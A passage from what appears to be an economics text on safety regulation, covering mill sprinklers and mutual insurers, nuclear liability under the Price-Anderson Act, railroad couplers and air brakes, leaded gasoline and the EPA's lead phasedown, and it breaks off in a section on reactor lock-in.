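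Many of the fires came from broken lanterns. Atkinson could find no safe lantern at a moderate price, so the insurers helped a manufacturer develop one, which took five years. Fires in factory roofs were traced to rats' nests made of oily waste, which can ignite by itself. The rats had built the nests behind the boarding at the eaves, so the mills tore out the boarding.

An automatic sprinkler is a water outlet sealed with solder that melts in the heat of a fire. By about 1880, a few mill owners had installed sprinklers voluntarily. Atkinson believed that without sprinklers, larger and faster mills would ruin the mutual insurance system. He told his fellow insurers that they must require sprinklers as a condition of cover, whatever the cost. Some were skeptical and two opposed him. Mills completed more than half of the installation within ten years and the rest within twenty.

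According to another chapter of the textbook, sprinklers cost an ordinary factory $3,000 to $5,000 and a large one about ten times as much, and it was not uncommon for lower premiums to repay the cost in four or five years. That is a return of 20 to 25 per cent a year, which suggests that sprinklers had been a good investment that most owners had not recognised. Insurers had the fire records to convince owners, who also wanted to prevent fires because their own buildings were at stake. The insurance covered property, but sprinklers made the mill workers safer too.

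Sprinklers seldom paid for themselves in small factories. Even a small system needed some of the same equipment as a large one, so few owners with less than $40,000 of insurance installed sprinklers.

Over more than twelve years, sprinklers put out 5,791 of 8,942 recorded fires without help and were practically useless in 483. Nearly half of the failures happened because someone had shut off the water or because the system was defective or incomplete, so inspectors had to keep coming back. The mutuals also changed lanterns, oils and roofs during those years, so it is hard to say how much of their success came from sprinklers alone.

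### Nuclear plants and the Price-Anderson Act

The 1905 boiler disaster in Brockton, Massachusetts, one of the worst Fitch describes, killed 58 people and destroyed about $250,000 of property. Insurers could cover losses of that size. When American utilities began planning nuclear plants in the 1950s, insurers had no accident record and only a handful of plants to spread the risk over. A 1957 study for the Atomic Energy Commission considered a major accident very unlikely but estimated that the worst case could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage.

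Insurers pooled their resources and offered up to $60 million of liability cover per nuclear plant, more than they had offered on any single risk before. Utilities and reactor suppliers were unwilling to bear the liability above that limit.

Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The operator of a large reactor had to buy the available private insurance, and the government agreed to pay up to $500 million on top of it. No one was liable for damage beyond the combined $560 million, which was 8 per cent of the property damage in the study's worst case.

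The liability limit weakened the incentive to prevent the largest accidents. The effect on a utility may have been small, since it would have gone bankrupt long before paying $7 billion. Accident victims were also better off with a guaranteed fund than with a claim on a bankrupt company. The limit may have mattered more for large reactor suppliers, which the act also protected and which had more to lose. The government relied on licensing, rather than the fear of lawsuits, to keep plants safe.

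In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's share with a charge that the operators of all large reactors would have to pay after a serious accident at any one reactor. The charge resembles the factory mutuals' power to collect extra money from their members, and it gives each operator a financial interest in how safely the others run their plants.

### Are insurers good regulators?

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that private insurers sometimes regulate safety better than governments do. Unlike officials, insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk. An agency usually has to require a device for everyone or no one, whereas an insurer can price the risk and let each firm decide whether the device is worth buying. In a shorter version for the Cato Institute, they add that insurers also press for common rules, as car insurers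 did with airbags. They accept that insurers' interests sometimes differ from society's.

Some of Ben-Shahar and Logue's best evidence comes from fuel storage tanks. A change in the law forced tank owners to move from government clean-up funds to private insurance, which charged less for safer tanks. Accidents fell by more than 20 per cent. They cite an estimate that Michigan alone avoided 3,000 leaks over eight years and saved $400 million in clean-up costs. This is good evidence that risk-based prices work better than a public fund without them, but it does not show that insured owners are more careful than owners who would have to pay for leaks themselves.

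The same problem affects the wider debate. In the invented workshop, an owner who could pay for all the harm bought the device even without insurance. A flat premium removed the reason to buy it and a risk-based premium restored that reason, so insurance did not improve safety overall. Insurance makes a workplace safer only if the owner would have done too little without it, because of poverty, ignorance or weak liability law.

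Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, also law professors, are prominent critics of the idea that insurers make good regulators. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, draws on their work for examples of insurers who charged too little to win customers, failed to coordinate with one another, or encouraged clients to tick boxes and hide information. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks and is interested in whether insurers could make AI developers more careful. He thinks insurance can help most with catastrophes that hurt people other than a firm's customers, because market pressure is weak there and managers tend to underestimate rare disasters. He concedes that insurers are unlikely to offer such cover in the right form unless governments require it. The history of nuclear power supports this, since private cover stopped far below the worst-case losses.

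Competition can also weaken insurers' standards, because an insurer that demands expensive repairs may lose the client to one that does not. Hartford had no American competitor for its first 17 years, and the factory mutuals inspected jointly, so owners had few chances to look for a more lenient insurer. But Hartford was still refusing doubtful boilers in 1909, when thirteen companies sold boiler insurance in the United States. It probably did so because a single explosion could cost it more than many years of the client's premiums.

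## Equipment that works only if rivals adopt it too: railroad couplers and air brakes

Sprinklers made a mill safer whether or not its rivals had them, but a railroad that put automatic couplers on its freight cars in 1880 would have gained almost nothing. Those cars spent much of their time in trains with other companies' cars, and a coupler can grip only another coupler of a matching shape. This is a *compatibility problem*, in which the value of a device to one firm depends on how many other firms have it.

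Suppose a coupler costs a railroad 6 a year per car and saves it 10 a year if every car it meets also has one. If only a share *s* of the other cars have one, the coupler saves 10*s*, so buying it pays only when *s* is above 60 per cent. Once everyone had adopted couplers, a railroad that removed them would save 6 and lose 10, so nobody would gain by cheating, as the makers in the first section's example could. The industry may therefore need a rule only to get past 60 per cent. But if the full saving were 4 instead of 10, buying would never pay, and only a permanent rule would keep couplers on the cars.

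### The work of a brakeman

The usual American coupler of the 1860s was the *link-and-pin*, an iron loop that fitted into a slot at the end of each car, where a pin held it in place. A brakeman stood between the cars as they rolled together, guided the loop in, and dropped the pin. Linda Hall Library's *Evolution of Couplers and Brakes on 19th Century Railroads* explains that he could lose a finger, a hand or his life through a moment's inattention. Cars also differed in the gap between the buffers, where the brakeman had to fit his body. ORHF, a railroad history website, cites an 1879 survey of five railroads in which this gap ranged from 12½ to 28 inches.

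To slow a freight train, brakemen climbed along the roofs and turned a handwheel on each car, often in the dark or on ice. Some fell, and others struck low bridges. McDonald (1993), in *The Federal Railroad Safety Program*, reports that in 1893 one trainman in nine was injured and one in 115 died. Coupling accounted for 44 per cent of the casualties.

Coupling accidents cost the railroads little. They killed 310 trainmen and injured 8,753 in 1893. At $200 per casualty, Aldrich's rough figure for a death before the 1908 liability law, the total would have been $1.8 million, and most injuries probably cost much less. In February 1893 an industry spokesman put the price of new couplers at $75 a car, or $75 million in all. Saving the full $1.8 million a year would have returned only 2.4 per cent on that investment, hardly enough to pay the interest on a loan. Other opponents of the law put the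 total at $25 to $30 million, which would make the return 6 or 7 per cent. Both estimates came from people who wanted to stop the law, and the gap between them suggests that nobody had worked out the cost with much care.

### Why passenger trains changed first

George Westinghouse patented his first air brake on 13 April 1869. It let the engineer apply the brakes on every car from the locomotive by sending compressed air down a pipe, but the brakes would not work if the train broke in two. In Westinghouse's later automatic brake, air pressure in the pipe kept the brakes off instead. When the pressure fell, whether the engineer lowered it or the pipe broke, air stored on each car applied the brakes.

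Usselman's *Air Brakes for Freight Trains* (1984) finds that passenger trains had almost completed the change to air brakes by 1877. In 1889, 92 per cent of passenger cars had automatic air brakes, compared with less than 8 per cent of freight cars.

Couplers followed the same pattern. Eli Janney, a Virginia store clerk, patented a coupler in 1873 that worked like two hands with hooked fingers and locked when the cars met. According to Invention & Technology's *The Strongest Handshake In The World*, the Pittsburgh, Fort Wayne and Chicago Railway tested it in 1874 and fitted it to 152 passenger cars within four years, but kept the link-and-pin on its 5,000 freight cars. Its parent, the Pennsylvania Railroad, adopted the Janney coupler for passenger cars in 1876 and left 13,697 freight cars unchanged. The managers plainly knew about the coupler and thought it good enough to buy.

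Passenger cars seldom left their own railroad, so a company could choose any coupler it liked for them. Freight cars traveled over other companies' lines, because unloading and reloading at every junction would have been slow and expensive. If a company put safer couplers on its freight cars, much of the benefit went to other lines, while its own brakemen still handled other companies' cars with links and pins.

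But ASME, the mechanical engineers' society, points out that passengers complained and sued after accidents. Compatibility may therefore explain less of the contrast between passenger and freight trains than it seems to.

Some western railroads help to separate the two explanations. The Central Pacific, Union Pacific, Santa Fe and Northern Pacific put air brakes on freight trains in the early 1880s, although those trains carried no passengers who might complain. Usselman notes that common ownership made it easier for the western companies to act at the same time. By 1891 between 75 and 80 per cent of the Northern Pacific's freight cars had air brakes, according to historical notes published by Stanford University. These lines also crossed mountains, where runaway trains were a costly danger, so the brakes were worth more to them from the start. Still, they adopted the brakes without a federal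 law, and they were the companies for which interchange mattered least.

### A brake for long trains and a standard coupler

Eastern railroads also had a sound technical reason to hesitate. On a long freight train, the air escaped only at the front of the pipe, so the front cars braked well before the rear ones, which then ran into them. The Master Car Builders' Association, a society of the managers who bought and repaired railroad cars, observed this problem when it tested brakes on the Burlington railroad in 1886 and 1887. Westinghouse solved it in 1887 with a wider pipe and a new valve that released air at each car, so the brakes came on almost together along the whole train.

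The association had also been putting off a decision about couplers for years. Inventors had taken out more than 4,000 coupler patents by 1887, and managers feared picking the wrong one. That year the association recommended the Janney type. The recommendation would have given a monopoly to McConway and Torley, the firm that held Janney's patents, but in 1888 the firm waived part of its rights so that rivals could make compatible couplers. The standard fixed only the outline of the gripping surfaces. Webb notes in *The Economics Of Railroad Construction* that makers could still vary the mechanism and the way it attached to the car.

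A standard specified which coupler railroads should buy but gave them no reason to buy it before their neighbors did. In 1888 less than a tenth of the nearly one million freight cars had safety couplers. Automatic coupling requires them on both cars, so if a tenth of cars have them and cars meet at random, only one coupling in a hundred is automatic.

Air brakes need even wider adoption, because a car without an air pipe cuts off the air to every car behind it. If a share *s* of cars have air brakes and crews assemble a long train at random, the engineer can brake *s*/(1 − *s*) cars on average. At 50 per cent that is one car, and at 90 per cent it is nine. Crews could move the cars with air brakes to the front, but the extra shunting took time and exposed the men to the danger of more coupling.

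Partial adoption of couplers could increase the danger. Government lawyers later told the Supreme Court that the deaths and injuries came especially from combining the old links with patent couplers that did not fit them.

### The Safety Appliance Act of 1893

Connecticut, Massachusetts and other states passed coupler laws in the 1880s, with little effect. A state could not easily regulate a car that arrived from another state, and the laws conflicted with one another.

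Lorenzo Coffin, an Iowa farmer, part-time preacher and former railroad land agent, began campaigning after he saw a brakeman's hand crushed between two cars. He wrote to railroad officials without success, then wrote newspaper articles and spoke to churches. He joined Iowa's railroad commission in 1883, got a state law passed, and went to Washington to lobby for a national one.

In 1889 and 1890 the new Interstate Commerce Commission published the first national accident statistics, which gave the campaign firm numbers. President Benjamin Harrison told Congress that trainmen faced a danger to life and limb "as great as that of a soldier in time of war".

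President Harrison signed the Safety Appliance Act, U.S. Congress' *An act to promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads*, on 2 March 1893. After 1 January 1898, railroads could not use a car in interstate traffic unless it coupled automatically on impact and a man could uncouple it without going between the cars. Every train also needed enough air-braked cars for the engineer to control its speed without hand brakes. Each violation carried a $100 penalty, and a worker hurt by illegal equipment could sue even if he had known of the danger and stayed in the job.

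Section 3 let a railroad that had put air brakes on enough of its cars to comply refuse cars from connecting lines or shippers if their brakes would not work with its own. Before the Act, an early adopter had to mix other companies' unbraked cars into its trains and lost much of the value of its brakes. Under Section 3 it could refuse those cars, and their owners risked losing through traffic until they installed compatible brakes. The threat was strongest once the big lines had complied, because a small railroad that turned away its neighbors' cars would mostly lose business. The section covered brakes but not couplers, for which Congress relied on the deadline alone.

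The railroads missed the deadline, and only 68 per cent of cars had safety couplers by mid-1898. The Act allowed the Commission to grant more time. *Extension of time to comply with sec. 1 and 2*, an entry in the Monthly Catalog of government publications, records that in December 1897 the Commission gave the railroads that asked another two years, on condition that they reported their progress every six months. The Commission later added seven months, to 1 August 1900. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Milestones in Railroad Safety* attributes the delay to the depression of the 1890s, which left the companies unable to afford taking unequipped cars out of service.

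Four days after the new deadline, a Southern Pacific brakeman named Johnson had to join a locomotive to a dining car at Promontory, Utah. The locomotive had a Janney coupler and the dining car had a Miller hook, an older passenger design. Both were automatic, but they wouldn't couple with each other. Johnson went between the vehicles and lost his hand. An appeals court held that the company had obeyed the law because each vehicle had an automatic coupler.

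In *Johnson v. Southern Pacific Company* (1904), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision. The Court said Congress had prescribed no particular design but required that whatever devices the railroads chose be "effectively interchangeable". Requiring only that each car have some automatic coupler would not have ensured that cars could couple automatically with each other, because the Commission had counted 47 styles in use in 1891. Congress had already settled the issue for later cases with a 1903 amendment that applied the coupler rule regardless of the make or type of the two couplers.

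The same amendment required at least half the cars in a train to have working power brakes under the engineer's control. The Commission raised the share to 75 per cent in 1905 and 85 per cent in 1910.

### Did the law force the change?

Webb reports that the share of railroad equipment with automatic couplers rose from less than 8 per cent in 1889 to 99.3 per cent in 1910, and the share with train brakes from under 12 per cent to over 98 per cent. Aldrich's table gives annual deaths per thousand trainmen, with British trainmen for comparison.

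| Deaths per 1,000 trainmen | 1889 | 1895 | 1901 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American, coupling | 1.73 | 1.20 | 0.78 |
| American, braking | 3.25 | 2.44 | 2.03 |
| American, all causes | 8.52 | 6.45 | 7.35 |
| British, coupling | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| British, all causes | 4.26 | 3.22 | 2.21 |

The first coupling figure is probably for 1893, because McDonald's counts for that year, 310 deaths among 179,636 trainmen, give a rate of 1.73 per thousand. The American coupling death rate more than halved and nearly reached the British one.

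The all-cause death rate rose after 1895, even though coupling and braking became safer, because deaths from other causes went up from 2.81 to 4.54 per thousand. Traffic was recovering from the depression, and busy railroads hired inexperienced men. The brakes may also have contributed by making longer and heavier trains practical, which let companies use some of the gain to carry more freight per train instead of to improve safety. That would be a railroad version of Peltzman's argument about drivers, but the effect can't be separated from that of busier lines using these figures.

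Aldrich sees the Act as speeding up a change already under way. Automatic couplers and air brakes raised productivity as well as safety, and the railroads began to install them on freight cars after 1888. On this reading, too few railroads had compatible equipment to make it worthwhile for the rest, and the law helped them reach that point sooner. The western lines' early use of air brakes supports his view.

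The economist Albert Fishlow estimated that air brakes raised productivity much less than innovations such as steel rails, and suggested that the railroads were right to delay them. Usselman thinks this may be correct in hindsight, but the Burlington managers' letters show that they did not know what the brakes would be worth. They argued for years about whether faster freight trains would save money.

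The industry's behavior also fits a compatibility problem poorly, since companies that are only waiting for each other should welcome a common rule. Some in the industry preferred one federal law to a patchwork of state laws, but many railroads fought the bill, and their lobbyists told legislators it would bankrupt the railroads. They may have objected mainly to how quickly the bill required the change, or to federal regulation as such.

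The timing of the injuries is the best evidence that the deadline mattered. McDonald's counts imply 49 coupling injuries per thousand trainmen in 1893 and 28 in 1899. The rate then dropped to 20 in 1900 and 11 in 1901, as the final deadline passed, and was still 11 in 1908. Compatibility would account for some of that sharp fall, since even with 68 per cent of cars equipped, fewer than half of random joins would be automatic. But the last third of the cars belonged to the companies least eager to buy, which equipped them when the extensions ran out.

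Nobody knows how long those companies would have held out without the Act. They would probably have adopted automatic couplers eventually, since no railroad had a reason to remove them once its neighbors had them. Brakes are less certain, because a company could own braked cars and still save money by neglecting the brakes or leaving them unconnected. Congress and the Commission had to keep raising the required share of brakes in use long after most cars had them.

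### Positive train control

Congress gave the railroads a similar order in October 2008, a month after a commuter train ran a red signal at Chatsworth, in Los Angeles, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The railroads had to install *positive train control* by the end of 2015 on main lines that carried passengers or the most poisonous chemicals. The system uses radios, trackside equipment and onboard computers to stop a train automatically if the engineer is about to pass a red signal or take a curve too fast.

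Compatibility was again a problem, because locomotives regularly run on other companies' tracks and have no protection there if they cannot receive the local signals by radio. The law therefore required the railroads' systems to work together. The large freight railroads agreed on common technical standards and jointly acquired radio frequencies, much as the Master Car Builders had agreed on a coupler outline, though this time the legal requirement came first.

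The cost was far harder to justify. In 2010 the government estimated it at roughly $10 to $13 billion over twenty years, and the savings from fewer accidents at less than $700 million. In the first section's notation, *c* was well above *H* unless the system also let railroads run more trains on the same track, which supporters expected and the railroads disputed. With couplers, a reluctant company could at least expect faster work in its yards.

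The railroads were not ready in 2015. They warned that they would stop carrying passengers and some chemicals rather than break the law, and Congress gave them until the end of 2018, with up to two more years for those that had made enough progress. In May 2015, an Amtrak train had taken a curve in Philadelphia at more than twice the speed limit and derailed, killing eight people. Investigators concluded that positive train control would have prevented the crash. In December 2020, the railroads finished installing it on the nearly 58,000 miles of line where it was required.

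## A harmful product whose makers controlled the evidence: leaded gasoline

In his campaign for safer railroad couplers, Lorenzo Coffin got firm numbers from a federal commission that counted dead and injured trainmen. Nobody kept such a count for leaded gasoline. For about forty years, the companies that sold the lead paid for nearly all the research on its dangers and told the public what the results meant.

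A party has *control of the evidence* when it profits from a product and also funds and interprets nearly all the research on its harm. This differs from honest uncertainty, in which nobody yet knows whether a product, such as a new dye, is harmful, and anyone may investigate. It also differs from simple concealment, in which the dye maker knows of the harm and hides the proof. A maker who controls the evidence may sincerely think the dye is safe, but the maker chooses whom to study, whom to compare them with and how sick a person must be to count as harmed, and nobody else is in a position to correct the mistakes. In the first section's symbols, *h* stays low because victims cannot prove their case, and *v* stays low because buyers see no reason to pay for a safer product.

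### Engine knock and two kinds of additive

A gasoline engine squeezes fuel and air together before a spark lights them. Squeezing harder gets more power from each gallon, but some of the mixture may then explode before the flame reaches it, making a sound called *knock*. A fuel's *octane* rating measures how well it resists knocking.

Charles Kettering, later head of research at GM, and his assistant Thomas Midgley began looking for a remedy in 1916. *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead* (Kovarik, 1994), a historian's study of GM's papers, describes two kinds of additive they considered. Benzene and ethanol worked only if they made up a tenth to a half of the fuel, while other chemicals worked at a few grams a gallon. On 9 December 1921, Midgley's team found that tetraethyl lead, a liquid compound of lead, was one of these. The amount needed to treat a gallon cost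 a penny.

In 1923 Midgley calculated that GM could make 3 cents a gallon on a fifth of the gasoline market, or about $36 million a year. GM and Standard Oil of New Jersey formed the Ethyl Corporation in 1924 to sell the lead additive, and DuPont, a large shareholder in GM, manufactured it.

Alcohol could also prevent knock, but it did not offer a company the same control over the market. According to the conference paper *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2003), three grams of the lead additive per gallon had the same anti-knock effect as about a pint and a half of ethanol. Kettering and Midgley patented several fuel blends, but engineers already knew alcohol well as a fuel, and any distiller could make it. Frank Howard, a patent attorney who later ran Ethyl, had told Standard Oil that a producer with exclusive rights to an anti-knock fuel "could absolutely dominate the entire motor fuel market". Alcohol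 would also have replaced up to a fifth of the gasoline in each gallon Standard Oil sold.

Kettering had still been interested in alcohol, because geologists expected American oil to run short within 20 or 30 years and he wanted high-compression engines that could switch to alcohol when it did. Two months before the discovery of the lead additive, Midgley drove a car from Dayton to Indianapolis on a 30 per cent alcohol blend to promote it to other engineers. Then new oil fields opened, lead proved profitable, and GM dropped the plan.

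### The Bayway deaths and the Surgeon General's review

Workers who made the additive at Standard Oil's refinery in Bayway, New Jersey, breathed concentrated lead vapor. In late October 1924 some of them began to hallucinate and became violent. Five died within a week, and about 35 others had severe symptoms, according to *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* (Needleman and Gee), a chapter published by the European Environment Agency. At least six more had already died at GM's and DuPont's plants. *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005) gives two tallies for the three sites, one of 12 deaths and one of about 19.

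New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of leaded gasoline. At a press conference, Midgley poured a liquid over his hands and sniffed it to show that brief contact was harmless. The next day the U.S. Bureau of Mines reported that animals breathing the exhaust were unharmed. GM had paid for the study, and the contract let the sponsors approve drafts and decide when to publish. Critics noted that the bureau had used few animals, kept their cages well ventilated and let no lead dust build up. The Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson had already refused to study the additive for GM because he wanted more freedom than the company offered.

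The Surgeon General held a conference in Washington on 20 May 1925. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, the country's leading authority on lead poisoning, said a factory might control its own conditions, but nobody could control conditions across a whole country. Howard called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and asked whether the nation should give it up because some animals had died in experiments. His argument shifted the burden of proof to the doctors, who had to demonstrate a harm that would take years to appear. The meeting was expected to last several days and cover alternatives, but it ended after one day without discussing them.

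Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of medical experts investigated. In seven months, the committee examined 252 garage workers, drivers and others, and found some damaged blood cells but no obvious poisoning. To judge the general public's exposure, it relied on a test by Ethyl's own laboratory, which concluded that 70 per cent of the lead stayed in the engine. The test engine had run for only 1,000 hours, and lead collects in a new engine at first. The deposits can't grow forever, so eventually most of the lead must leave through the exhaust. One member's very tentative estimate was 0.02 micrograms of lead per cubic meter of air. In 1977, when there was far more traffic, Philadelphia's air contained 1.3 to 1.6 micrograms.

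The committee reported in January 1926 that there were "no good grounds" for a ban, provided that regulations controlled the fuel's use. It warned that wider use and longer exposure might change this conclusion and urged the Public Health Service to keep investigating, which the service never did. Ethyl resumed sales, and by the mid-1930s at least 70 per cent of American gasoline contained its product.

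### Was a safer fuel affordable in the 1920s?

Kovarik argues that the companies lied when they said there was no alternative. Midgley told chemists in April 1925 that tetraethyl lead was the only material available, although he had written in 1922 that alcohol and benzene were known to reduce knock. A Commerce Department report from the week before the conference noted that two dozen other industrial countries routinely used alcohol blends. That September, Howard wrote to Kettering that benzene blends were as good as leaded gasoline or better, and that Standard's own blend was too well established around Baltimore and Washington to replace. The companies that developed leaded gasoline call this history distorted, but their own letters make it very hard to defend their claim that there was no alternative.

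The price is less clear. If alcohol makes up a fifth of the fuel, it adds 0.2 × (*a* − *g*) to the cost of a gallon, where *a* is the price of alcohol and *g* the price of gasoline. To match lead, which added a penny a gallon, alcohol could cost at most 5 cents a gallon more than gasoline. Ford, GM's rival, told a committee member that producers could reportedly make alcohol for 10 to 20 cents a gallon. If gasoline cost 10 cents at the refinery, the blend would have cost between nothing and 2 cents extra. But Midgley had estimated $2 a gallon for alcohol from cornstalks and other farm waste, which would have added 38 cents to a gallon of the blend. He gave that figure in 1921, while he was promoting alcohol and had no lead to sell, so it is hard to dismiss as a sales pitch for lead. It may still have been far too high for alcohol from grain.

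Supply was a problem too. Midgley's profit estimate implies a national market of 6 billion gallons a year, and making all of it a 20 per cent alcohol blend would have taken 1.2 billion gallons of alcohol. American distilleries had made at least 90 million gallons a year for lamps around 1860. Alcohol blends could also separate if water got into the tank, although small amounts of other chemicals prevented this. Benzene was scarcer than gasoline, and later research showed that it causes cancer.

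In the 1930s a company sold an alcohol blend called Agrol at 2,000 stations in the United States. Drivers paid the same price for it as for leaded gasoline, but dealers paid an extra penny a gallon to handle it, and the plant that made it had closed by 1939. Ethyl meanwhile refused to supply its additive to wholesalers who used alcohol or benzene in their other fuels, and it lost an antitrust case over its sales practices in 1940. Agrol's failure is therefore weak evidence that alcohol could not compete on equal terms.

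Midgley's plan to earn 3 cents on a penny's worth of lead assumed that drivers would pay about 4 cents extra for a gallon that didn't knock. At that price, a seller could have broken even by blending in alcohol that cost up to 20 cents a gallon more than gasoline. Some drivers in the 1920s could probably have afforded a safer premium fuel, though its sellers would have made much less money. The evidence doesn't show that alcohol could have replaced lead in every car at a similar cost.

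### Robert Kehoe's standard of proof

Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist at the University of Cincinnati, spoke for the industry at the 1925 conference. Ethyl, GM and DuPont gave $130,000 to found a laboratory for him at the university, and he was also Ethyl's medical director. Needleman and Gee write that Ethyl and GM funded and conducted all studies of the additive for the next 40 years.

Kehoe held that people naturally absorb lead, that the body can cope with it, that it is harmless below a threshold, and that the public was far below it. He had people eat or breathe measured amounts of lead for months or years. From this work he set the threshold at 80 micrograms per deciliter of blood for adults and 60 for children, the levels at which doctors could see symptoms. Doctors used the adult figure to diagnose lead poisoning until 1980. By this standard, a child with a level of 40 who struggled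 at school did not have lead poisoning, so the case could not count as evidence against the threshold.

Kehoe also chose poor comparison groups. He first compared workers who handled the additive with others in the same plant, who were breathing lead too. After critics objected, he studied farmers in a remote Mexican village and found lead in them too, but their food and utensils contained it. Because lead was common in people, he assumed it was natural and therefore harmless.

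### How the companies lost control

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, began studying lead pollution while measuring lead in meteorites to find the age of the Earth. Lead from the air, his clothes and his hair kept contaminating his samples. After learning to keep it out, he could see how much lead other laboratories had mistaken for a natural background. In 1965 he reported that the air of the northern hemisphere contained about 1,000 times the natural amount of lead. He later confirmed the rise in polar ice, where older layers held much less.

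Kehoe, who reviewed the article before publication, called Patterson "woefully ignorant" but recommended printing it so that others could demolish it. Patterson then lost contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute. His figures showed that modern lead exposure was abnormal, but were not enough by themselves to establish that it made anyone ill.

Public funding for research on children began in 1970. The psychiatrist Herbert Needleman and his colleagues measured lead in the baby teeth of more than 2,000 schoolchildren. They reported in 1979 that children with more lead scored about five points lower on average on intelligence tests, after allowing for differences such as family income. Critics with ties to the lead industry later accused Needleman of manipulating data, but an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) panel and a federal misconduct inquiry cleared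 him. Needleman co-wrote the chapter cited here, so he is not a neutral source on the dispute, but other researchers around the world replicated his findings.

Carmakers turned against lead because it ruins catalytic converters, which GM planned to use to make the deep cuts in other exhaust pollutants required by the Clean Air Act of 1970. GM had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962. The EPA required stations to sell unleaded gasoline for the new cars and in 1973, citing health, ordered refiners to reduce the average lead content of all their gasoline. A newspaper advertisement from the industry side claimed that removing lead would waste a million barrels of oil a day, while the EPA estimated 30,000. Ethyl and DuPont sued and won, but in 1976 the full appeals court upheld the rule, holding that the agency could act before it had proof of actual harm.

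Catalytic converters probably removed more lead than the health rules did. *The Market-based Lead Phasedown* (Newell and Rogers, 2003) credits the limits on refiners with about 36 per cent of the reduction between 1979 and 1988, and attributes most of the phase-out to drivers replacing old cars. The health evidence mattered more in the 1980s, when it led the government to speed up the phase-out. The Reagan administration planned in 1981 to loosen the limits but tightened them in 1982. *Leading the Charge* (Loeb) notes that many refiners who had fought regulation for decades now opposed loosening it. Large refiners had already paid for equipment that replaced lead, and strict limits hurt smaller rivals that had not.

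### The EPA's 1985 analysis

In March 1985 the EPA cut the limit on lead in leaded gasoline from 1.10 grams per gallon to 0.50 in July and 0.10 in January 1986. Its economists had compared the costs and benefits in *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues, 1985). They estimated the cost as the difference between two runs of a computer model of American refineries, one with the old limit and one with the new.

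| Effect of the rule in 1986 | Millions of 1983 dollars |
|---|---|
| Children's medical care and remedial teaching | 600 |
| Less damage to engines and exhausts | 914 |
| Better fuel economy | 187 |
| Less of other exhaust pollutants | 222 |
| Fewer illnesses and deaths from high blood pressure | 5,897 |
| Total benefits | 7,821 |
| Refining costs | 608 |
| Net benefit | 7,213 |
| Net benefit without blood pressure | 1,316 |

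The children's figure is $3,500 for each of the 172,000 children whom the rule would keep below 25 micrograms per deciliter. It leaves out any lasting loss of intelligence and any benefit to children already below that level. Most of the blood-pressure figure comes from about 5,000 deaths avoided among middle-aged white men, valued at $1 million each. The EPA did not rely on this figure because the research behind it was so new. Without it, benefits were still about three times the cost.

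The savings on repairs and fuel alone came to $1.1 billion, more than the whole cost of refining. Drivers could have had these savings by buying unleaded gasoline, but many did not believe in them or had never heard of them. A driver who covered 10,000 miles a year would save about $17 on maintenance but, at 15 miles to the gallon, pay about $47 more for unleaded fuel. Stations charged about 7 cents more per gallon for it, although it cost under 2 cents more to produce. About one in six cars that needed unleaded gasoline was running on leaded, and EPA (1985) blamed this for lead use that far exceeded its 1982 forecast.

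### Trading lead credits

From late 1982, refiners could trade the right to use lead. Under the limit of 1.10 grams per gallon, a refinery that made 100 million gallons with 0.80 grams of lead per gallon could sell 30 million grams of credits. Another refinery could buy them and make the same amount of gasoline with 1.40 grams per gallon. Total lead stayed the same, but the refiner that could replace lead more cheaply replaced more of it. In 1985 refiners could also bank credits by cutting lead early and use them in 1986 and 1987, when the limit was 0.10 grams.

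Refiners traded heavily in lead credits, which covered about 7 per cent of the lead in use in 1983 and over half by mid-1987. Schwartz and colleagues expected banking to save about $200 million, and refiners banked credits for 10.6 billion grams of lead, more than forecast. The EPA did not collect credit prices, so estimates that trading saved hundreds of millions of dollars rest on anecdotal reports that credits sold for a few cents a gram.

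Trading unexpectedly brought back alcohol, because service stations found that adding it to leaded gasoline lowered the lead in each gallon and earned them credits. By 1986, about 600 of these blenders were reporting trades, more than twice the number of refineries, and their error-filled paperwork overwhelmed the EPA's checks. Refiners replaced about two-thirds of the octane from lead through extra processing and the rest with additives.

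### Road fuel and aviation fuel

The EPA allowed 0.10 grams to remain because tests suggested that some older engines needed a little lead to protect their valves, according to *Air Pollution* (1986), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO. The United States banned leaded gasoline for road vehicles in 1996. Children's average blood lead fell from 16.5 micrograms per deciliter in the mid-1970s to 3.6 by 1996, though lead from paint and food cans was falling too. Other governments hesitated partly because they were unsure about the alternatives and the cost to their refineries, according to EPA's *Implementer's Guide to Phasing Out Lead in Gasoline*. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded gasoline for cars, stopped in July 2021.

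The American ban exempted aircraft, and most small piston-engine planes still use leaded fuel in 2026. The usual grade, called "low lead", may contain about 2.1 grams a gallon, almost as much as the average gallon of American car gasoline in 1973. The EPA concluded in October 2023 that lead from these planes endangers public health. A 2024 law requires airports that sold the fuel in 2022 to keep selling it until the end of 2030, unless a suitable unleaded fuel arrives sooner. The Federal Aviation Administration approved one unleaded replacement in 2022, but few airports have sold it, and some owners have reported damage to paint and fuel-tank sealant. High-performance engines need the extra octane that lead provides, and regulators are cautious because an engine failure after take-off can kill the people on board.

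## Early commitment to one design: nuclear power reactors

Small aircraft still use leaded fuel partly because of *lock-in*, where a design's early lead makes it hard to replace even if a better one exists.

An early lead matters most when a design becomes cheaper with use. Builders learn from each unit, and larger production runs spread the cost of tooling, as they did for airbags. Parts makers, welders and inspectors also specialise in the popular design, so a firm that picks another one has to train its own. Power plants, unlike railroad couplers, do not have to fit together, so a utility can choose an unusual reactor if it is willing to pay the extra cost.

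In this invented example, the cost of a power plant falls by 10 per cent each time the number built doubles. The first plant of the older design costs 100, and the first plant of the newer design costs 90.

| Plants of that design built | Cost of the latest plant, older design | Cost of the latest plant, newer design |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 90 |
| 2 | 90 | 81 |
| 4 | 81 | 73 |
| 8 | 73 | 66 |
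| 16 | 66 | 59 |
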